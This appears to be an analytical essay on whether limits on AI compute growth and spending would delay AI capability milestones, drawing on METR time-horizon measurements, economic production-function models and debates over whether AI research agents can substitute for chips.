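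Committing this early avoids the delay but increases the risk. In April 2026, Quartz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. If that happened, investors would probably start to behave as Edelman and Ho expected. Companies that need new chip factories will also have to wait four or five years for them, the longest lead time in the table.

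### The limit on share

OpenAI could also grow faster than the industry because most of the world's AI chips were doing something else. This can't continue indefinitely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15–20% of the world's operating compute. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after five years it is

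20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%.

From then on, they can grow hardly any faster than the world total. The limit comes sooner if other leading developers grow at the same pace. The top five used between 38% and about half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. At the same growth rates, they would be using all of it by some point between mid-2028 and mid-2029. In practice they would slow down earlier, because other companies hold long contracts for much of the world's compute and would want a high price to give it up.

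The leading developers could then keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry did. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending would have to rise by a factor of

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 a year.

To sustain this growth, spending would have to rise from the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects for 2027 to about $4 trillion in 2028, $11 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030. The last figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. If chips improved by only 30% a year, the longer-run rate that Epoch AI also uses, spending would have to triple every year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the world economy.

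Maintaining even the present 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales requires spending to rise by 68% a year. TrendForce expects spending to rise by 60% in 2027, partly because of higher prices.

### When spending stops growing

Nesov made a similar argument in 2025 about the largest training systems. Their computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one planned at Abilene for 2026, while their cost grew 2.35-fold a year. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the $140 billion system was barely plausible, and that the $770 billion one would not be built unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expected between 2022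 and 2028 would then take until about 2050.

The forecast for Abilene was accurate. Nesov expected 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for November is equivalent to about 400,000. The budgets also look less far-fetched than they did in 2025. A $140 billion system would cost less than a tenth of what TrendForce expects nine companies to spend in 2027, though a $770 billion system would cost about half.

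Commenters on Nesov's post thought the later slowdown would be milder. One pointed out that Nvidia's high profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this happens only once and saves less than three years out of 22. Another commenter, whose estimates for the next few years use the same growth rates as Dean's forecast, expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, combining 1.3-fold growth from producing more chips with 1.2-fold from better ones. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

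Financial analysts' consensus forecast is that hyperscalers' capital expenditure will level off in 2027, while Allianz Trade expects global AI capital expenditure to peak in 2028. Given the analysts' record, spending could well keep rising for longer.

The world's total compute would keep growing for years after spending stopped rising, because companies would still be buying more computing power each year than the year before. Suppose that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and again in 2027, and that spending then stays flat while chips improve by 49% a year. Ignoring chips that companies retire, the total would grow as follows:

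| Year | H100-equivalents sold | World total at year end | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 81 million | 134 million | 2.5× |
| 2028 | 121 million | 255 million | 1.9× |
| 2029 | 180 million | 435 million | 1.7× |
| 2030 | 269 million | 704 million | 1.6× |

In this scenario, the world would have about 35 times as much AI compute at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025. If the total had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 100 times as much.

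## How much would slower compute growth delay capable AI?

A slowdown in compute growth would probably delay the most demanding capabilities by one to several years, and the nearest ones hardly at all. The main attempt to calculate the delay is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving one halves the other. Time horizons have since grown almost twice as fast as they assumed, which shortens the delays their model implies.

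### Why time horizons might grow in step with compute

The model has four main quantities:

- *Y* is the 50% time horizon.
- *C* is the compute a developer uses for training.
- *E* is the compute it uses for experiments.
- *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, which converts training compute into effective compute, *A* × *C*.

Whitfill and colleagues make two assumptions about them. The first is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

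*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *F* can be any smooth function. The second is that methods improve through experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The left side is how fast methods improve. λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as methods improve. Economists use the same kind of formula for research in general.

The result follows in four steps. All growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold growth.

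1. Dividing the second formula by *A* gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β.
2. This rate can stay constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast. Methods therefore settle at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experimental compute. When compute grows as fast as it has recently, they get close to this rate within months.
3. Effective compute grows at the rate of training compute plus the rate of methods. Multiplying the sum by ε, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, gives the growth rate of the time horizon.
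4. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, then

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this requires ε to have been constant. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it will stay constant, so the coefficient of *g* is also constant.

Steady growth in the past can't show that compute caused the rise in time horizons, because anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit just as well. The causal claim depends on the two assumptions, and Whitfill and colleagues tested the first separately.

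### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, models that differ only in training compute should lie on a straight line when the logarithm of the time horizon is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The lines for families trained with different methods should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

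This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing for a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant among the models behind METR's trend. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. The R² rose to 0.949. The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much compute with the same methods multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 (10^0.454).

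The slope is compatible with the historical trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. The time horizon then grows 3.3-fold (14^0.454), so it doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. But this is only weak confirmation, because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the 3.5-fold figure from that same trend, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

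The test supports a stable link between training compute and time horizons, although two families are a small sample. It does not address the second assumption, that more compute for experiments produces better methods. There is also some sign of diminishing returns, since a curve that bends downwards (R² = 0.972) fits the adjusted data slightly better than a straight line.

### The forecast from OpenAI's plans

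To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's compute. They estimated its past research compute from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

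Under the forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches that horizon seven years later than it would if the trend continued. A one-week horizon at 50% success arrives only about two years later.

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, at about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. To reach one working month, the 50% horizon has to double almost four times and the 80% horizon about seven times.

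If returns diminish, the delays are longer still. With the bending line, a one-week horizon at 50% comes seven years late instead of two.

### How long a delay lasts

Anyone can do a simpler version of the calculation. Suppose that a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable on the tasks it used until May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the time horizon has to double

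log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 times.

With a seven-month doubling time, this takes about two years. If compute growth halves at the start, the doubling time becomes 14 months and the wait becomes about four years. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, according to Faisal, and with that figure the wait is one year, or two with slower compute growth. The table also shows the result for a starting point of 40 hours, roughly what the best models can now do:

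| Time horizon at the start | Doubling time before the slowdown | Wait for one working month | Wait if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| 16 hours | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

When compute growth halves, the remaining time to a milestone doubles, so a milestone that would have been two years away arrives two years late. Faster progress before the slowdown leaves less time remaining and so shortens the delay. A milestone reached before the slowdown isn't delayed.

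### What METR measured in 2026

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached a horizon of one working week in January 2028. GPT-6 Astra had reached about that level by autumn 2026, more than a year earlier.

This suggests that Whitfill and colleagues' starting trend was too slow. It also counts against the version with diminishing returns, which predicts that time horizons grow more slowly as compute rises. It doesn't show that they were wrong about slowdowns, since compute was still growing fast.

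The exact lead is uncertain because, by the spring, METR's older tasks were too short to measure the best models precisely. The Decoder reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at no less than 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks in January, the set included 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

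Near this limit, estimates depend heavily on choices in the analysis. In a March note, METR (2026) showed that excluding publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowers it to 9 hours, even though this raises the model's score, because without the few failures on easy tasks the fitted curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. But ErnestScribbler found that another correction, accounting for people's failed attempts, raises time horizons by 28–47%.

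In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but METR judged it roughly on trend. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had the same problem with its tests of hacking skills. The longest task in those tests takes a person 12 hours, and the newest models almost always solved the longest tasks.

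The working-week figure comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and most of the human completion times behind it are estimates. In the March note, METR found that such estimates are usually within a factor of four of the true time, so the true figure could be well above or below a working week.

If the new figures are about right, the best models will probably reach a 50% time horizon of one working month before slower compute growth can delay them. Suppose their time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and compute growth halves at the end of 2027. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it passes one working month in mid-2027. If it doubles every seven months, it does so early in 2028, about a month later than it would have without the slowdown.

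A slowdown matters more for longer tasks. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it would delay the models' reaching tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) from mid-2028 to early 2029. With a seven-month doubling time, the delay would be from early 2030 to spring 2032.

These dates apply to software tasks with clear goals. On real work, models may have much further to go. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For the same models, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

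Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. His figures also cover only a few months. But if he is right about the level, a one-month horizon with 80% success on real work is more than nine doublings away. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, getting there would take until the second half of 2029, so a slowdown in 2028 would delay it.

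More compute may also improve models' judgement less than their programming. In the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to show a trend, so nobody can say how slower compute growth would affect progress on them.

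### Do the assumptions hold?

The simplest version of the model leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits research. In an appendix they add human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring is likely to slow along with construction, because investors pay for both, and in that case the 50% figure is correct.

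Leaving out research by AI systems is more serious. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems' research. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only as long as extra labour, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of compute.

The derivation also depends on a steady trend, and that trend broke after 2024. On METR's January task set, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks, because METR's earlier set gave 109 days for the period since 2024, but both sets show faster growth.

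Compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. For compute alone to shorten the doubling time from 196 days to 3.6 months, it would have had to grow eight- or ninefold a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

The acceleration is even larger when measured by difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Models' time horizons passed through most of that 2-to-30-minute range between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which reached about an hour. Time horizons then rose from one hour to more than five in about nine months.

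Something other than compute growth, most likely reinforcement learning, therefore changed the relationship between compute and time horizons. If it gave a one-off boost, time horizons will go back to doubling every seven months from a higher starting point, and the model's estimated delays for distant milestones will still be roughly right. If it permanently increased what developers get from each unit of compute, the delays will be about half as long as estimated. The November measurements favour a permanent increase, since time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months about two years after the first reasoning models.

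OpenAI's plans have changed as well. Epoch AI calculates that if the company has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep getting about 40% more efficient each year, compute would grow 3.5-fold a year instead of about fourfold, only about 10% slower in logarithmic terms. So it is still reasonable to expect the main slowdown in 2028 or later.

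The model's predicted delays depend on how fast compute grows rather than how much there is, so larger construction plans don't necessarily shorten them. If OpenAI reaches the most compute it can afford sooner, its growth also slows sooner. The forecast also covers only OpenAI, which was chosen because it had the most data available. Anthropic's compute has been growing faster, so its models could keep improving quickly after OpenAI's slow down.

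### What continues when spending is flat

Even if spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing for years, and researchers could train new models on the chips they already had. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

In the model, if spending is flat after 2027 and chips improve by 49% a year, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold in the three years to the end of 2030. That growth would have taken 1.8 years at the earlier pace of 2.5-fold a year, so as a rough estimate, time horizons at the end of 2030 would be about 1.2 years behind.

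The leading developers would fall further behind their own trend, because they have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. If a developer's compute had been growing fourfold a year and its share of the world's chips stopped rising at the end of 2027, it would be 1.8 years behind that trend by the end of 2030.

The delay would keep growing as long as spending stayed flat, because total compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips improve. If chips improved by 49% a year, a developer used to fourfold annual growth in compute would progress at about 29% of its earlier pace. At 30% a year, the longer-run rate of improvement, it would progress at about 19% of that pace.

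A developer could also move some of its chips from experiments to final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one appendix that these runs take a tenth of a developer's research compute. If the developer doubled that share, its next model would have a time horizon about 1.4 times as long (2^0.454), while experiments would lose only a ninth of their compute. If time horizons double every seven months, that gain equals about three months of progress.

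Moving chips from customers to research could give a larger boost. A company that splits its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI did in 2025, could double its research compute if it stopped serving customers. But that equals only half a year of growth at a fourfold annual rate, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Moving a smaller share is more realistic, but either way the gain comes only once.

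Research would continue even if a developer got no new chips. In the model's second formula, *A*^β rises linearly when experimental compute is constant, so methods keep improving but at an ever slower rate. A slowdown in construction would also take time to affect released models, because developers need months to run experiments and train models on new compute. In the model, new compute improves AI immediately.

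## Can AI systems that do research replace more chips?

AI systems that do research can replace some chips, and they may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. They probably can't replace chips indefinitely, because researchers have to test most ideas in experiments, and experiments need compute. The limit depends on how well extra research labour makes up for a shortage of experiments, which nobody has measured reliably.

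### How progress could speed up without new hardware

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do everything its researchers do. If copies of the system find a way to run it with half the compute, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The larger group finds further improvements, which allow still more copies. If each round takes less time than the last, progress accelerates without any new chips. Forecasters call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

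New ideas become harder to find as methods improve, which slows research. If AI labour could fully replace compute in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's formula for research, each doubling of methods would also double the research input. Progress would then accelerate whenever λ (the effect of extra input) is larger than β (the growing difficulty of finding ideas). For example, if twice the input makes research 1.7 times as fast and each doubling of methods makes the next one 1.5 times as hard, each doubling takes 12% less time than the one before (1.5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.88).

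The main objection is that experiments need compute. If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a thousand experiments a day, most of the researchers would be waiting for a turn. They could use the time to choose and design better experiments. But once the experiments were about as good as they could be, adding more researchers would achieve little.

### How the answer depends on one parameter

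Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs gives. A common version is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour from people and AI, and *Y* is the resulting research effort. All three equal 1 today, and the halves give both inputs equal weight. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and labour alone can raise *Y* without limit. If it is below zero, they are complements, and *Y* can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) while compute stays at today's level. At exactly zero, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*KL*), and labour alone can again raise *Y* without limit.

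This is the research effort, relative to today, if labour grows and compute for experiments doesn't:

| ρ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | No limit |
| 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 2.4 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times. A modest speed-up is therefore compatible with almost any value of ρ, and is weak evidence about what would happen later. Progress would also slow again once research effort reached a ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

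### Attempts to estimate the parameter

Economists usually measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for compute and research labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. By this method, σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

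Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. As training runs grow, a given amount of compute allows fewer of these experiments. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

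The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, wages were a falling share of companies' spending. That looks like substitution of compute for labour if the input is compute, which was getting cheaper, but like dependence on experiments if the input is experiments, which were getting more expensive.

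Neither estimate deserves much weight. There were only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most of them. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate in effect reflects only how the number of employees changed. The first estimate avoids that problem, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result so much.

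The choice between them matters a great deal for the software-only argument. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as λ exceeds β. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research that found this possible but had mixed evidence. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as methods improve. They think that is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

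Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, but based its case for a bottleneck on the rest of the economy, where complementary inputs are common. One study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a similar value in AI research would be enough to end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

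The AI Futures Project instead used interviews and surveys to estimate that ten times as much compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort, while 100 times as many human programmers gives about twice the effort. At those rates, matching a tenfold increase in compute would take more than 400 times the programming labour. These estimates are judgements about changes nobody has tried. The labour estimate also covers only extra programmers, and the group expects better research judgement to help far more.

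The group also tested what would happen in its forecasting model if compute stopped growing. With Kokotajlo's parameters at the time, a freeze from the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039. A freeze from the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year, because less progress remained to be made. These dates are outdated, but in this model, AI's help with coding made up for only part of the missing compute.

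### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that evidence from factories applies to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that unlimited labour could make AI research about 2 to 100 times faster. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.

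They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

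Davidson's next reply is that better methods reduce the compute experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the compute they need doesn't fall relative to the frontier. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

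This is a good answer to the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. But if many new methods help only at larger scale, the growth of training runs may itself have kept algorithmic progress going, and a fixed stock of chips would end that growth.

Davidson also argues that a bottleneck limits progress only if it blocks every route to better AI, including small experiments, better experimental design, new training data and better tools for existing models. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. That is an intuition, though he formed it partly in conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum speed-up is low.

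He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In the formula above, ten times the labour gives nearly the same result at either value, but 100,000 times the labour increases research effort 20-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 316-fold if it is 0. He put the chance at 10–40% that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

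The arguments so far concern AI systems that could do all of a researcher's work. OpenAI has published the most detail on how much of that work AI systems already do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal, so the agents may not explain the increase in experiments.

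A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

The agents are much better at some parts of research than at others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code for running models. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

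This unevenness limits the gain. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and doing more of the other work can't make up for it, even infinitely fast AI for the rest can't make research more than ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit. In its model, better AI does more research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a fixed stock of chips would be enough.

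OpenAI's figures also don't measure the pace of progress. A company could double the share of tasks its agents complete without improving its models any faster, if the remaining tasks or a shortage of compute held it back. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, and thinks compute may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Why Google DeepMind and METR reached different results

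In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI development, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

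A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI could help in these ways without speeding up progress, for example if the help only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Kavukcuoglu's statement is therefore compatible with the earlier one, though it gives AI much more of the credit.

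METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled is harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's steady index, because both measure how fast a company's models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

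The chart is also consistent with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a one-off jump when Anthropic trained the larger Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a jump alone could explain the public models, but that the unreleased models METR included rule this out.

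The acceleration is more certain than how much of it came from AI. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and its 80% estimate applies only to the current pace. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

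The simplest explanation for the difference between the companies is that Anthropic was further ahead in automating its research. The companies may also use different indices. Google DeepMind's statement came from the company itself, while METR is independent. Anthropic's results don't establish that AI has doubled the pace of the whole industry.

They did surprise people who follow the subject closely. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

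### What a doubling reveals about the bottleneck

Cotra argues that if AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. If larger training runs supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress, and that part didn't speed up, better methods must have arrived 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double.

Researchers also need compute for experiments to find those methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that ρ is zero. She therefore squares the acceleration, which she rounds to between 2 and 3, and gets a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She then raises this to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

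These figures describe a speed-up of everything a researcher does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one that a company would value as much as having its technical staff, without AI, do four hours of work in every hour. This is worth more than employing four times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work. Redwood Research thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time.

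The formula shows how little a single doubling reveals about ρ. For research effort to rise 2.5- to 3-fold with the same compute for experiments, labour would have to rise

- 6- to 9-fold if ρ is 0
- 8- to 12-fold if ρ is −0.2
- 11- to 22-fold if ρ is −0.4

With a substitution parameter of −1, this couldn't happen, because the gain can't be more than twofold. The staff's estimate of 12 fits both −0.2 and −0.4, and it is too rough to rule out zero. Yet with unlimited labour, the gain stays below sixfold at −0.4, while there is no limit at zero.

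Davidson (2026) drew much the same conclusion from METR's report in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the report rules out the strong view that progress can go no faster than its slowest input, since labour accelerated and compute growth did not. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that begins later, which he had always found more plausible. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress then keeps accelerating.

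Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

A security restriction at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model, and in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had experiments waiting. This doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, and researchers may just have used whatever chips were available.

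### More chips also mean more AI researchers

AI systems that do research run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the compute that runs these systems from the compute used for experiments and for training, and a shortage of any of these can hold back progress. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run more of these systems only by making them more efficient or by taking chips from other uses.

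OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, enough to rent 33 to 50 H100s around the clock at $2 to $3 an hour each. A thousand such researchers would need the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s, and probably fewer, because list prices include a profit. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. If AI use per researcher grew another tenfold at the same unit cost, agents could take up a large part of that capacity.

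New chips relieve both shortages at once. Suppose that AI does nearly all the research and that labour is already ten times today's level. A company can then double its AI researchers through better methods alone, or double its chips and use them for both AI researchers and experiments:

| ρ | Research effort at the start | Twice the AI researchers | Twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3× | 7.5× | 8.7× |
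| −0.2 | 2.8× | 3.6× | 5.5× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 1.9× | 3.6× |

Doubling the chips doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ. The new chips help mainly by running more AI researchers if labour and compute are substitutes, and mainly by raising the limit that compute for experiments sets on research if they are complements. Data-centre construction therefore speeds up automated research in either case, and matters most if the objection about experiments is right.

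If slower construction halved compute growth, and that halved the pace of progress, a lasting doubling of the pace from research by AI systems would cancel out the slowdown. But the doubling at Anthropic happened while the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Nobody has yet observed what AI systems that do research can achieve at a leading company whose compute has stopped growing.
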